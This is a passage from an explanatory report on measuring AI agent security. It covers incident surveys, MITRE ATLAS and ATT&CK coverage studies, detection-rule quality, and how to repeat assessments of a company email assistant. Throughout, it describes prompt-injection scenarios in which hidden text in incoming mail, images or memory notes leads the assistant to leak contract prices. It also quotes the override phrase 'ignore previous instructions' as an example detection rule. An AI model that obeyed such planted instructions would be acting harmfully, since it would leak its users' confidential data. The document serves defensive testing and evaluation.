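The company's relevant denominator is the number of emails its assistant reads. It could search a year of incoming mail for known attack phrases and signs of hidden text, have someone check the matches, and report the confirmed attempts per 100,000 emails. This rate would be a minimum, since the search would miss some hostile emails. The company should record the search method with the result, because a longer list of phrases could raise the rate even if attackers' behaviour hadn't changed.

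### What counts as an incident

Surveys can include incidents that companies would never publish. In October 2026, IRONSCALES (2026), which sells email security, announced that 77% of organisations had experienced a security incident related to AI agents in the past year. *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the polling company Censuswide surveyed 501 US IT and security professionals from 9 to 17 September. Respondents were middle managers or above at companies with 1,000 to 10,000 staff. Only 57% reported a confirmed incident, so the 77% includes many companies that only suspected one.

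The survey's definition of an incident was also very broad. IRONSCALES' chief executive told Hinton that it covered any action an agent took on the basis of content that later proved "malicious, misleading, or unauthorized". When Hinton asked whether this included an AI tool summarising a phishing email that nobody acted on, the answer was yes. By that standard, the company's assistant would have an incident the first time its morning summary included a phishing email that the mail filter had missed.

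The types of incident show how much the total combines. The last column converts the results to shares of all 501 respondents:

| What happened | Share of the 384 companies with an incident | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tool summarised or acted on a malicious email | 42% | 32% |
| An attacker used an AI tool in a phishing attempt | 41% | 31% |
| An AI tool exposed sensitive information | About a third | About a quarter |
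| An AI tool wrongly triggered a payment, workflow or system change | About a third | About a quarter |

The second type may not involve the company's own agent, because an attacker can write a phishing email with any chatbot. The last two are much closer to the harm the company fears, but they include suspected cases and could include honest mistakes. IRONSCALES has no data on financial losses.

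Even with a strict definition of an incident, the share of companies with at least one would be a poor measure of the risk from each agent. If a company had 1,000 agents and each had an independent 0.15% chance of an incident in a year, the chance of at least one would be 78%. Larger companies would therefore tend to report more incidents even if their agents were equally safe.

Other surveys give very different figures. Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), from an AI security company, found that 15% of respondents had reported a security incident involving generative AI in the past year. Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident" in the last year*, reports a figure almost six times as high from the software company ServiceNow. The surveys covered different years, groups and kinds of system, so the difference doesn't measure how fast the danger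 grew. Companies that sell security or management software also benefit from high figures, so readers have reason to check how each survey defines an incident.

Surveys can also produce figures that are too low, because respondents can report only what they noticed. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), a survey by the security training organisation SANS, found that only 25% of practitioners said they tracked the share of real threats that their AI security tools caught. In the same survey, 78% of organisations reported attacks that used AI, which 45% had confirmed and 33% suspected. This figure covers attacks made with AI, so it shouldn't be added to a count of attacks on agents.

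### Who uses the catalogues

No published survey appears to measure how many organisations use ATLAS or a similar catalogue to assess their agents. The closest figures in the SANS survey concern formal programmes for managing AI risk, which may not use a catalogue. Asked the same question, half of the security leaders but only 36% of practitioners said their organisation had such a programme.

A survey could overstate how many organisations use attack catalogues. A head of security might report that the organisation uses ATLAS because a policy mentions it, even though the analysts have never opened it. Asking the analysts which techniques they tested in the past year, and which release of the catalogue they used, would be more informative.

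## Studies of coverage and gaps

"Coverage" can mean either how many of the known threats a catalogue contains or how many of a catalogue's techniques an organisation has tested, detects or blocks. If a catalogue left out attacks on memory, the company could block everything in it and report 100% coverage while a note planted in the assistant's memory still leaked the company's contract prices every month.

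Even under the second meaning, one system can have several coverage figures. Suppose 40 techniques apply to the assistant. The company has assigned a control to 32 of them, tested 18, and found that the control stopped the attack in 11. It could report coverage of 80%, 45% or 28%, and the highest figure takes the least work to obtain.

### Whether the catalogues contain the known threats

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, compared 16 security frameworks, including ATLAS, with a list of threats to systems in which several agents work together. They built the list in four steps:

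1. They wrote a technical description of such systems, in 86 chapters.
2. They had a generative AI model look for threats in each part of the description and explain how each one differed from the known risks of single models. This produced about 1,700 candidates.
3. A specialist in agent systems reviewed the candidates and removed or revised those that were redundant, wrong or out of scope.
4. They planned a separate literature search for each threat. These searches were still under way when they published.

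The final list has 193 main threats in nine categories. The researchers scored every framework against every threat on a three-point scale and set 2 as the minimum expected average. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the project behind the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, came first with 65.3%, ahead of ATLAS. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office did best on threats that arise while developers build or run a system. Five threats appeared in none of the frameworks.

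The weakest category was non-determinism, or unpredictable behaviour, with an average score of 1.231. Data leakage was next, at 1.340.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covered a majority of any category, which seems inconsistent with OWASP's 65.3%. The likely explanation is that the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is a share of the maximum, so a framework that covered no threats would still get 33%. If the scores were rescaled so that no coverage counted as zero, OWASP's result would be about 48%, and the average for non-determinism would be about 12%.

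Low scores were likely because the researchers asked the model for threats that existing guidance had not described. The scores also depend on what each framework is for. ATLAS lists attackers' actions, so it leaves out an agent's unpredictability. Some problems also appear on the list several times. Six of the threats concern what a screen hides from the people who approve or supervise an agent's actions, so a framework that doesn't discuss screens loses points on all six.

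The list is more useful for finding ideas than for scoring. One threat it describes is an approval request that goes through automatically if nobody answers in time. An attacker could trigger such a request on a Friday evening, and the agent would act before anyone returned on Monday. If the company requires its assistant to get approval before writing to new addresses, the company should check that an unanswered request counts as a refusal.

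### A reported gap that did not exist

Claims about what a catalogue lacks go out of date quickly, and some are wrong when they appear. A draft Cloud Security Alliance note from March 2026 says that ATLAS has no tactics for lateral movement or for command and control. The July 2026 release has both, and according to MITRE's data file, both predate the note: Command and Control dates from April 2024 and Lateral Movement from October 2025.

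The note's counts of ATLAS techniques and sub-techniques match those in MITRE's September 2025 release. Relying on that release would explain why the note misses Lateral Movement, which MITRE added a month later. It would not explain the error about Command and Control, which was already one of the release's 15 tactics.

Anyone who reads that a catalogue has a gap should therefore check which release the critic used and then search the current one. A tactic may be listed there but still be poorly covered. Lateral Movement, for example, has only three techniques in the July release, and a critic could reasonably argue that this is too few for systems in which agents pass work to each other.

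### A rule set that covers 92% of SAF-MCP

Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is a set of detection rules that search the text of MCP tool descriptions and responses for suspicious patterns. *SAFE-MCP Gap Analysis* (2026), apparently written by ATR's developers, compares version 0.4.0 of the rules with SAF-MCP, then called SAFE-MCP. The rules cover 78 of the catalogue's 85 techniques (91.8%). The table lists the gaps that the analysis explains.

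| Technique without a rule | Why the rules miss it | What would help instead |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Escape via Server Exec | The escape happens while the server is running | A stronger sandbox and monitoring of the running server |
| Server Proxy Masquerade | A separate program intercepts the traffic, while the real server's code is clean | Certificates that prove the identity of each side |
| Server Version Enumeration | The attacker's probing leaves no trace in the server's code | Limits on requests, and hidden version numbers |
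| Debugging Tool Exploitation | The flaw lies in how a debugging tool behaves when it runs | A new rule, and monitoring of access to the tool |
| Multimodal Prompt Injection via Images/Audio | The rules read only text | Software that turns images and sound into text first |
| Cross-Chain Laundering via Bridges/DEXs | Moving stolen cryptocurrency leaves no pattern in a tool's description | Analysis of cryptocurrency transactions |

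The table has six rows because the analysis describes only six gaps, although it reports seven. Either one description is missing or the correct result is 79 of 85 (92.9%).

The reasons are more useful to the company than the percentage. Laundering cryptocurrency is irrelevant to an assistant that reads mail, but images matter because sales letters are full of them. An outsider could put the instructions in an image, and the rules would not detect them. The company would learn from this list, but not from the 91.8% figure, that it needs to convert images to text before scanning them.

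The coverage of the 78 techniques is also open to some doubt. *SAFE-MCP Gap Analysis* gives no results from attacks, so the figure means only that a suitable rule exists for each technique. A rule that searches for known patterns can miss an instruction phrased in new words, as could the scans of public web pages. The rules also can't catch every attack under these techniques before a server runs, although the analysis credits them with catching all 78 techniques at that stage. For example, the text of a hostile email sent later isn't in the server's code when the rules check it.

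### How security products used ATT&CK

Buyers of ordinary security software have relied on coverage figures for much longer. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, examined whether those figures are a good measure of a product. They studied the rules of three commercial products that look for attacks on company computers, and those of Sigma, a public collection anyone can contribute to. The rules date from October 2022, when ATT&CK's matrix for company networks had 191 techniques.

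| Rule set | Rules labelled with a technique | Techniques with at least one rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |

Splunk had almost twice as many rules as Elastic but covered only eight more techniques. A technique counts as covered if it has at least one rule, and between 10% and 13% of the techniques had only one. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique.

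A rule labelled with an attack technique may detect only a small part of that technique. For example, Elastic labels one rule Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, a technique that covers many ways of sending stolen data out. The rule flags only email traffic on port 26, an unusual channel that one family of malware uses. An attacker who used any other port would avoid the rule, and it can also flag legitimate traffic because some mail servers use port 26.

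Vendors also rated many of the rules as low or medium risk. When Virkud and colleagues removed these rules, coverage by the commercial products fell to about 25%. An overworked security team may never look at alerts from the removed rules, which account for about half of the advertised coverage.

Fifty-three of the 191 techniques had no rule in any of the three products. The researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques and found three main reasons. Some techniques are hard to detect without many false alarms, as MITRE often warns. Some take place where the product can't monitor them, for example on social media. Others can be recognised only by someone who knows what is normal in that company. This kind of product therefore could not cover every technique.

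Coverage also varied widely between tactics, which the average does not show. All three products had rules for 11 of the 13 techniques for gaining higher privileges. For Exfiltration, the tactic that matters most to a company worried about data theft, all three had rules for only one of the nine techniques, and five had no rule in any product.

The vendors also labelled the same threats differently. The researchers found 37 threats, such as particular malware and software flaws, named in the rule sets of at least two products. The labels often differed even where the rules were meant to detect the same behaviour, and each label was defensible. Two products could therefore detect the same attack but report coverage of different techniques.

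These products have changed since 2022, so the percentages are out of date, but detection rules that don't work in practice still seem to be a problem. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* reports a finding by the security company CardinalOps that, on average, 13% of companies' detection rules can never trigger because of missing log fields and misconfigured data sources. Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, reports on research in which 47% of 14,652 detections needed fixing. CardinalOps sells software for managing such rules, but a company can check the claim on its own system by simulating an attack and seeing whether the alert appears.

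### MITRE's alternative to the heatmap

Security teams often present coverage as a heatmap, a copy of the ATT&CK matrix with the covered techniques in green. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense examined the detection behind such coverage in 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs. According to the Center's *Blog Posts*, the study shows that linking rules to ATT&CK does not by itself show the depth or quality of detection. A follow-up based on the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in what the rules detect and weaknesses in how they detect it.

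In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) describes what the centre proposes to measure instead, starting with implementation coverage. An implementation is a distinct way of carrying out a technique, more general than one attacker's exact commands. For example, an attacker can schedule a task on a Windows computer through PowerShell, through the `schtasks.exe` program or by editing the Registry directly. Each leaves different traces. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8.

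The second measure is detection quality, which consists of robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the signal that a rule matches. Precision is how well that signal separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that matches a particular file name may be precise, but an attacker can evade it by renaming the file.

The same measures suit the company's assistant. Suppose the assistant could send data out in four ways: by email, in documents, in customer records and in generated images. If the company monitored only email, its implementation coverage of Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation would be 1/4, although a heatmap would show the technique in green. Three possible rules for the email route also differ in quality:

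| What the rule flags | Robustness | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail that contains "ignore previous instructions" | Low, because the attacker can use other words | Low to moderate, because articles about prompt injection contain the phrase too |
| Outgoing mail to an address the employee has never used | Fairly high, because most outsiders need the prices to reach a new address | Low, because sales staff often write to new customers |
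| Outgoing mail that contains a current contract price | Moderate, because the hidden text can tell the assistant to disguise the figures | Moderate, because customers have good reason to receive their own prices |

The company could raise an urgent alert only when a message meets both the second and third conditions. This would be more precise than using either condition alone, but an attacker could avoid the alert by evading just one.

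Feffer also describes a standalone calculator that scores rules automatically. The centre used a language model to extract implementations from ATT&CK's examples and Atomic Red Team, an open collection of small attack tests. The calculator compares each rule with those implementations and looks up standard scores for the robustness and precision of the data the rule uses.

Its data sources are Windows logs, so it can't yet score a rule that depends on what an agent has read. A company would have to make its own list of implementations for its assistant, and the result depends on how finely it divides them. If it counted shared documents and private documents separately, 1/4 would become 1/5 without any change in the assistant. The fraction also gives every implementation equal weight, even if attackers nearly always use the same one. A score of 8/8 would mean only that the rules detect every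 implementation on the list, which may be incomplete.

### Why matching a control to a technique doesn't test it

Arora and Hastings (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, propose a framework called MAAIS (Multilayer Agentic AI Security), which arranges controls for agents in seven layers. They base it on a review of earlier research and validate it by matching the layers to ATLAS tactics. These are three of the 12 matches:

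| ATLAS tactic | MAAIS layers |
|---|---|
| Execution | Agent Execution and Control |
| Credential Access | User and Access Management |
| Exfiltration | Data Security; Infrastructure Security |

The matching shows that the framework has controls relevant to each of the 12 tactics, but not that any of them work, because it doesn't involve running any attacks. For example, the Data Security layer includes access control, and the Infrastructure Security layer includes dividing the network into separate parts. Both are sensible, but the theft of the contract prices uses only access that the assistant is meant to have, so it could succeed even if both controls worked as designed.

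Matching a layer to a whole tactic is also very coarse. The layer for Execution includes a sandbox, but in the analysis of OpenClaw, a sandbox left the risk of data theft unchanged because the email tool ran outside it. Two companies could both match a sandbox to Execution even if one runs every tool inside it and the other runs only a few.

The comparison leaves out four of the 16 tactics in the current release of ATLAS: Resource Development, Lateral Movement, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Lateral Movement had been added to ATLAS only weeks before the paper appeared, but AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging had been there since 2021. ATT&CK has neither of these two, so the validation omits the part of ATLAS most specific to AI.

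A real test compares results with and without the control. The company could send its assistant the same 200 hostile emails twice, first with approval for new addresses switched off and then with it on. If the prices leaked 20 times in the first run and once in the second, the company would know roughly how much the control helps against those emails.

### Whether catalogues encourage box-ticking

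Coverage figures are attractive because managers can understand them at a glance and vendors can advertise them. Virkud and colleagues found at least 19 security vendors that used ATT&CK in their marketing, and cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used it to judge the products they had installed. In their conference slides, they use the equation "99% Coverage = 99% Secure" to illustrate the risk that people will mistake coverage for security.

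Once a coverage figure becomes a target, the easiest way to raise it is to write one simple rule for each empty box. A team that did this for the assistant might add a rule for a single known phrase, turn LLM Prompt Injection green and move on. Another team could spend the same month limiting what the assistant can search, which would make it safer but turn fewer boxes green. Security Boulevard's *What Does MITRE ATT&CK Coverage Really Mean?* (2026) calls the pursuit of 100% "Bingo" and advises companies to resist it. Like MITRE's OpenClaw investigation, it recommends looking for chokepoints instead.

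A shared list is useful because people seldom notice what they have left out. ATR's developers might have known in general that their rules check only text, but comparing the rules with SAF-MCP produced a specific warning about images and sound. Uber's own list of 17 techniques has no tactic for stealing credentials, which anyone can see by comparing it with ATLAS. *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, an article by the research firm Forrester, warns buyers about vendors that boast of 100% in MITRE's product tests, but still recommends using the detailed results to find where each tool is weak and what should supplement it.

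The two positions are compatible if a company investigates each empty box and doesn't take a green one as proof of security. A box may be empty for a good reason, such as when the technique needs a tool the assistant doesn't have. Writing the reason down takes a minute and lets a colleague challenge it. Without a shared list, a company can overlook images entirely and nobody has to explain why.

However, an empty box doesn't always mean a missing defence. Vendors label the same behaviour differently, so a product may already detect an attack under another technique's name. Before the company buys something to fill a gap, it should run the attack and see whether any existing alert goes off.

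## Repeating an assessment to track risk

A system's first recorded assessment is the baseline against which the company compares later ones. Suppose the contract prices leaked in 12 of 100 attempts in January and in 5 of 100 in July. The assistant may have become safer, but the number could also have fallen because the testers wrote weaker emails or changed the rules for counting a leak, or by chance. To find out which, the company needs detailed records of the January assessment as well as its result.

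### A procedure for repeat assessments

A repeatable assessment has six steps:

1. Record the system in enough detail that somebody else could rebuild it.
2. Choose a release of the catalogue and save a copy of its data file.
3. Go through the techniques, select those that apply and write down why the others don't.
4. Rate or test each selected technique.
5. Store the tests, the transcripts and the rules for judging success.
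6. Repeat the assessment on a schedule and after any change of model, tool or permission.

For the company's assistant, the record of the system would cover these parts:

| Part | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and its settings | A newer version may resist injection better or worse |
| Instructions | The full text of the developer's instructions | One added sentence can change how the assistant treats outside mail |
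| Tools | Each tool's version and description | The model reads the descriptions |
| Permissions | The folders it can search and the addresses it can write to | These limit what an attacker can steal and where it can go |
| Memory | Whether it is on, and a copy of the saved notes | An old note can change a new answer |
| Safeguards | Mail filters, approval rules and blocked pictures | The company may change these without touching the assistant |

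A vendor can replace a model without changing the product's name. Scheduled repeats matter mainly because the company can't respond to a change that nobody has announced. If the vendor doesn't disclose the version, the company should record the date and note that the version is unknown.

The company should also record the catalogue's exact release. MITRE's *Version History* links to preserved copies of past ATT&CK releases, so an assessor can look up an entry as it stood at the baseline. A whole number, such as 19, marks a main ATT&CK release, while a point release, such as 19.1, usually brings only corrections. ATLAS releases are now labelled by year and month, such as 2026.07, and the company should record that label rather than the date inside the file. The July file lists the collection as last modified by MITRE on 27 May 2026, which is also the date CyberDefenders give for the May release.

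The list of exclusions is easy to neglect, but it saves work later if each entry gives a specific reason rather than just "not relevant". For example, the company might exclude Command and Scripting Interpreter because "the assistant can't run code". If it later adds a tool that analyses spreadsheets by running code, it can search the list for every exclusion that depended on that reason.

Few companies can test every applicable technique. A company could rate most of them by expert judgement, using AIVSS or another method, and test those that could lead to serious harm. It should record whether it rated or tested each technique. If somebody rated a control as strong in January and it fails a test in July, the control may have been just as weak in January.

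Transcripts take little space, and the company can't recreate them once the model has changed. They should include every tool call as well as the assistant's answers. The judging rules include the program that searches for the prices, the instructions given to human reviewers and the version of any model used as a judge. The company should restrict access to all this material, since a collection of emails that successfully attack its assistant would be valuable to an attacker.

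Repeating the full assessment after every small change would take too much work. After a change, the company could instead run the tests for its most serious harms and review the exclusions that the change affects. It could repeat the full assessment every six months.

### Saving the results in a Navigator layer

Navigator, MITRE's web application for annotating a matrix, saves its annotations in a file called a layer. The table shows the main fields in the layer format, with a possible entry for the theft of the contract prices.

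| Field | What it holds | The company's entry for July |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | The name of the layer | Assistant, July assessment, ATLAS 2026.07 |
| `techniqueID` | The technique's identifier | AML.T0086 (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation) |
| `enabled` | Whether the technique counts in this layer | true |
| `score` | One number | 10, the company's code for "the attack got through" |
| `comment` | Free text | Prices left by email; no leak through picture links |
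| `metadata` | Named values that the user chooses | Attempts: 100; successes: 5; test set: fixed; judge: version 2 |
| `links` | Web addresses | The folder with the transcripts |

For an excluded technique, the company would set `enabled` to false and put the reason in the comment. Navigator can hide such techniques or show them in grey. Showing them in grey is better for an assessment because the exclusions stay visible.

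Some features of the format can spoil a comparison. If a layer for ATT&CK doesn't state the catalogue's version, the default is the current one, so a file from January could be read against July's catalogue. A colour chosen by hand also overrides the one set by the score. If the company copies January's layer and updates only the scores, a box painted green by hand will stay green after the control has failed. According to MITRE's *Comparing Layers in ATT&CK Navigator* (2019), the export to Excel keeps the colours but not the scores. The company should therefore save the layer in its original format, JSON, a plain text format that programs can read.

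The 2019 guide also explains how to combine two layers. Its example adds the scores of two hacking groups to find the techniques they share, and it suggests the same method for an organisation's coverage at two dates. The company could score January's results as 1 (the attack got through) or 2 (a control stopped it), and July's as 10 or 20. Entering the expression "a + b" then gives each technique a total that shows what happened to it:

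| Total | January | July | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Stopped | Stopped | Nothing urgent |
| 21 | Got through | Stopped | Check that the improvement is real |
| 12 | Stopped | Got through | Investigate first |
| 11 | Got through | Got through | Ask why nobody has fixed it |
| 10 or 20 | Not tested | Tested | Treat as new information, not as a change |
| 1 or 2 | Tested | Not tested | Find out why the test is missing |

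Techniques left blank add nothing to the total, so these codes distinguish an untested technique from one that failed. If failure were coded as 0 and success as 1, untested and failed techniques would both add 0.

MITRE maintains a separate version of Navigator for ATLAS and publishes the ATLAS data in a format that Navigator can read. The threat-intelligence firm dogesec explains how to load ATLAS into the ordinary ATT&CK Navigator instead, which suits a team that wants both catalogues in one place, though dogesec admits that the result is not perfect. The ATLAS website also offers layers for individual case studies, which MITRE announced in its *July 2022* (2022) release notes. If the company combined the layer for EchoLeak with its own results, it could see which steps of that attack it had never tested.

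### Four things that can change between two dates

A result can change because of the system, the attackers' methods, the catalogue or the measuring method. Each needs a different remedy.

| What changed | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The vendor replaces the model | Compare the two records of the system, and run the same tests on both versions if the old one is still available |
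| The attackers' methods | Somebody publishes a better way to disguise hidden text | Use a fixed test set for comparison and a renewed one for current attacks |
| The catalogue | MITRE adds ten techniques that apply to the assistant | Report the original list and the additions separately |
| The measuring method | A new judge also searches picture links for the prices | Apply the new judge to January's transcripts |

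The fixed set would contain January's emails, word for word, with the same mailbox, task and number of attempts. Any difference in results would then come from chance or from changes in the assistant or its safeguards. But a fixed set gradually becomes a poor measure of danger, because the people who maintain the mail filter may adjust it to those emails and a vendor may train its next model on similar ones. The company should keep the emails private and avoid using them to tune its own defences.

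The renewed set would contain the strongest attacks that the testers can find or write in July, including any from recent case reports. It is a better guide to what an attacker could do now. However, the difference between January's result and the renewed set's result mixes a change in the assistant with a change in the attacks. If the January version is still available, the company can separate them by running both sets on both versions. The results might look like this:

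| | January's assistant | July's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| January's emails (fixed set) | 12% | 5% |
| July's emails (renewed set) | 30% | 20% |

July's assistant does better than January's against both sets, so the company's work has helped. But the attacks improved more than the assistant did, so the success rate of the best available attacks rose from 12% in January to 20% in July. A company that ran only the fixed set would report a fall from 12% to 5%, even though an attacker with up-to-date methods now has a better chance of succeeding than in January.

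If the vendor has withdrawn the old model, the company can't measure the 30%. It can still keep July's emails and reuse them unchanged the following January, so that each assessment shares a set of emails with the previous one.

Changes to the measuring method are the easiest to correct, provided the company has the transcripts. Suppose January's judge searched only outgoing mail and found 12 leaks. July's judge also searches picture links, and it finds 15 leaks in January's transcripts. The fair comparison is between 15 and July's 5, because the same judge produced both numbers. An assessor should likewise calculate the AIVSS scores for both dates with the same version of the formula.

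The four kinds of change can also happen together. If the vendor replaces the model in the same week that the company introduces an approval rule, running the fixed set only after both changes will show just their combined effect. Running the set after each change would take little extra time and show which one helped.

No published study appears to have repeated a full catalogue-based assessment of one deployed agent. In the closest examples, CAISI kept the model the same and changed the attacks, while Anthropic's June 2026 system card compared two models on the same test. These comparisons support the advice to separate changes in the system from changes in the attacks, but neither followed a company's assistant through changes in its tools, permissions and memory. It is therefore unknown how much risk ratings for such an assistant normally vary between assessments.

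### How quickly the catalogues change

ATLAS has more than tripled its number of techniques since 2022:

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.1, July 2022 | 16 | 30 | 17 |
| 5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| 2026.05, May 2026 | 16 | About 101 | About 69 |
| 2026.07, July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 |

Suppose a company tested controls for all 66 techniques in release 5.0.0 and then did nothing until July 2026. Even if MITRE had kept all 66, the company's coverage would have fallen from 100% to 65%. Its assistant would be no easier to attack with the original techniques, but the company would not know how well it was protected against the 35 added since.

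The growth has also been uneven. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, release 5.1.0 already had 84 techniques in November 2025, two months after release 5.0.0. Assessments in September and November would therefore have used quite different lists. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so the list can change 12 times a year. The company could keep the same release for six months at a time, read the notes for each new release as it comes out, and test any urgent addition separately.

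People also count the entries differently. For what appears to be the May 2026 release, EC-Council, a training organisation, gives 170 techniques, including sub-techniques, while CyberDefenders gives about 101. A manager who saw 101 in one presentation and 170 in the next might think the number of threats had risen by two-thirds.

A catalogue can change even if its number of techniques barely does. The number was about the same in May and July 2026, but in July MITRE divided AI Agent Tool Poisoning into three sub-techniques. If the company's old test used a calendar tool with a hostile description, the result still applies to the Definition and Instructions sub-technique. The test did not cover malicious program code or hostile search results, so the company should mark Implementation and Runtime Response as untested.

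Renaming a technique can also look like a change in coverage. In release 5.0.0, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. A spreadsheet that matched entries by name would show one technique removed and another added.

### The split of Defense Evasion

On 28 April 2026, version 19 of ATT&CK replaced the Defense Evasion tactic with two others. Stealth covers hiding malicious activity within legitimate behaviour, and Defense Impairment covers disabling or weakening security measures. D3 Security notes in *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* that attackers' behaviour did not change that day, only the categories.

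The split still affects any result reported by tactic. For example, Anthropic mapped the activity of 832 accounts to ATT&CK over the year to March 2026 and found that they had used AI for all 14 tactics. Someone who mapped the same activity to version 19 could report 15 tactics.

Matching by identifier works well for renamed techniques but fails here, because Stealth now has the identifier TA0005, which used to belong to Defense Evasion. A program that compared the two versions by identifier would treat Stealth as the old tactic and report the techniques that moved to Defense Impairment as lost coverage. ATLAS also has its own Defense Evasion tactic, which still links to TA0005 and so now leads to Stealth. A saved result should therefore include the identifier, the name and the release.

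A team's software may require the change. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* says that users who create or edit a custom rule in Elastic's security product can choose only tactics and techniques from version 19. A team that edits its rules one at a time could have some under the old tactic and some under the new ones for months. Teams should instead save a copy of the old labels, then move all the affected rules together.

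### Carrying old results into a new release

When a new release comes out, the company has to decide which of its old results still apply. MITRE's release notes for ATT&CK help by listing entries that were revoked, deprecated or deleted. A revoked entry has a replacement. For example, version 19 replaced Default Credentials, in the matrix for industrial systems, with a sub-technique of Insecure Credentials. A deprecated entry is out of use and has no replacement, and a deleted entry is no longer in the data.

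| Change to the entry | What to do with the old result |
|---|---|
| Corrected spelling, link or other small detail | Keep it |
| New name, same meaning | Keep it under the same identifier |
| New description | Read the description and check that the old test still fits |
| Division into several entries | Move it to the part that the test covered, and mark the others as untested |
| Replacement by another entry | Move it to the replacement if both cover the same behaviour |
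| Removal without a replacement | Keep it with the original list, but leave it out of the new one |
| Addition | Mark the entry as untested |

The company shouldn't delete results for a deprecated technique, because MITRE can bring one back. Version 20 of ATT&CK restored a technique for attacks on mobile phones that had last appeared in version 11, according to MITRE.

*ATT&CK Sync* (2023), a free set of tools from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, finds the entries that need attention. The user selects their current version and the one they want, and the website lists every change between them, which helps teams that have skipped several releases. ATT&CK Sync also provides the changes as a machine-readable file, with a sample spreadsheet that shows them beside an organisation's own entries.

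The centre has since built the same function into its Mappings Editor, a web application for linking security controls to ATT&CK techniques. Bergeron and Robbins (2025), in *Get in Sync with ATT&CK and CTID*, describe how it works:

1. The user uploads the existing mappings and selects the new version of ATT&CK.
2. The editor flags each mapping whose technique has changed.
3. The user can hide all the others.
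4. A side panel shows changes to the technique's identifier, name, description or mitigations.
5. The user decides what to do, updates the status of the mapping and moves on to the next.

The decision in the last step is the difficult part, and the editor doesn't automate it. An old result can still be valid after its entry is flagged. MITRE's *May 2026 ICS Updates* (2026), a Navigator layer for the industrial matrix, colours each entry by how it changed in version 19.1. It marks 44 entries, all changed by patches, meaning small corrections such as fixing a typing error or a broken link, so a team that repeated all 44 tests would have wasted its time.

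A company should count entries rather than coloured boxes. In the same layer, 44 entries fill 59 boxes because a technique appears in a separate column for each tactic it serves. If a control fails against a technique that serves three tactics, the heatmap shows that one failure three times.

These tools are for ATT&CK. MITRE's ATLAS team keeps its own copy of the ATT&CK Sync code on GitHub, but the code may not work with ATLAS data. The company can instead use a short program to compare two ATLAS data files and list the identifiers that are new, missing, or have a different name, description or maturity level. If the company uses the maturity level in a risk rating, a rise from Demonstrated to Realized could raise the rating even though the assistant hasn't changed.

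### When coverage falls but protection improves

Suppose 50 techniques applied to the company's assistant at the baseline, and the company had tested controls that stopped 40 of them. Its coverage, in the sense of techniques that it can block, was 80%. Six months later, a new release has added 10 techniques that apply to the assistant, and the company can block 44 of the 60:

| List | Baseline | Six months later |
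|---|---|---|
| The original 50 techniques | 40 of 50 (80%) | 42 of 50 (84%) |
| The 10 new techniques | – | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| All current techniques | 40 of 50 (80%) | 44 of 60 (73%) |

The security team can block two more of the original techniques than before, but a report that gave only the last row would show a fall from 80% to 73%. Managers might conclude that the team had let its defences weaken. Giving only the first row would also mislead them, because it would leave out eight known attacks that the company can't yet stop. The company should report the first two rows and explain that the total fell because the catalogue grew.

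The rise from 40 to 42 could mean that the company added two controls, or that it added five and lost three, for example because a new version of the mail software dropped a filter. Combining the two Navigator layers would show any such loss, since the three lost techniques would have a total of 12.

The company also has to apply the same standard at both dates. Suppose it counts a technique as blocked only when every attempt fails. If it raises the number of attempts from 20 to 200, some controls that would have passed before will fail, and coverage will fall because the test is stricter.

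### Whether a fall in attack success is real

In the example at the start of this section, the attack success rate fell from 12 in 100 attempts to 5 in 100. If the attempts are independent, the usual approximate formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the size of the fall:

(0.12 − 0.05) ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 100 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 100)

The best estimate is a fall of 7 points, plus or minus nearly 8, so the true change could be anything from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of about 15. An improvement is more plausible than a deterioration, but the company shouldn't present it as established.

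Making four times as many attempts halves the width of the interval. If the company makes 400 attempts at each date and gets the same rates (48 successes, then 20), the interval narrows to about 3 to 11 points. This excludes zero, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Attempts are seldom independent, however. Those with the same email share its wording, its disguise and the task that the hidden text sets, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the 100 attempts consisted of 20 different emails, each sent five times:

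| Email | Leaks in January | Leaks in July | Fall in the email's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 points |
| B | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 80 points |
| C | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60 points |
| The other 17 | 0 of 85 | 0 of 85 | 0 points |
| All 20 | 12 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 7 points |

The whole improvement comes from two emails. To allow for this, the company can calculate the fall for each email and base the interval on how much those 20 numbers vary. The interval is then roughly −3 to 17 points, wider than before. The table also shows that email A still works every time, which the average does not show.

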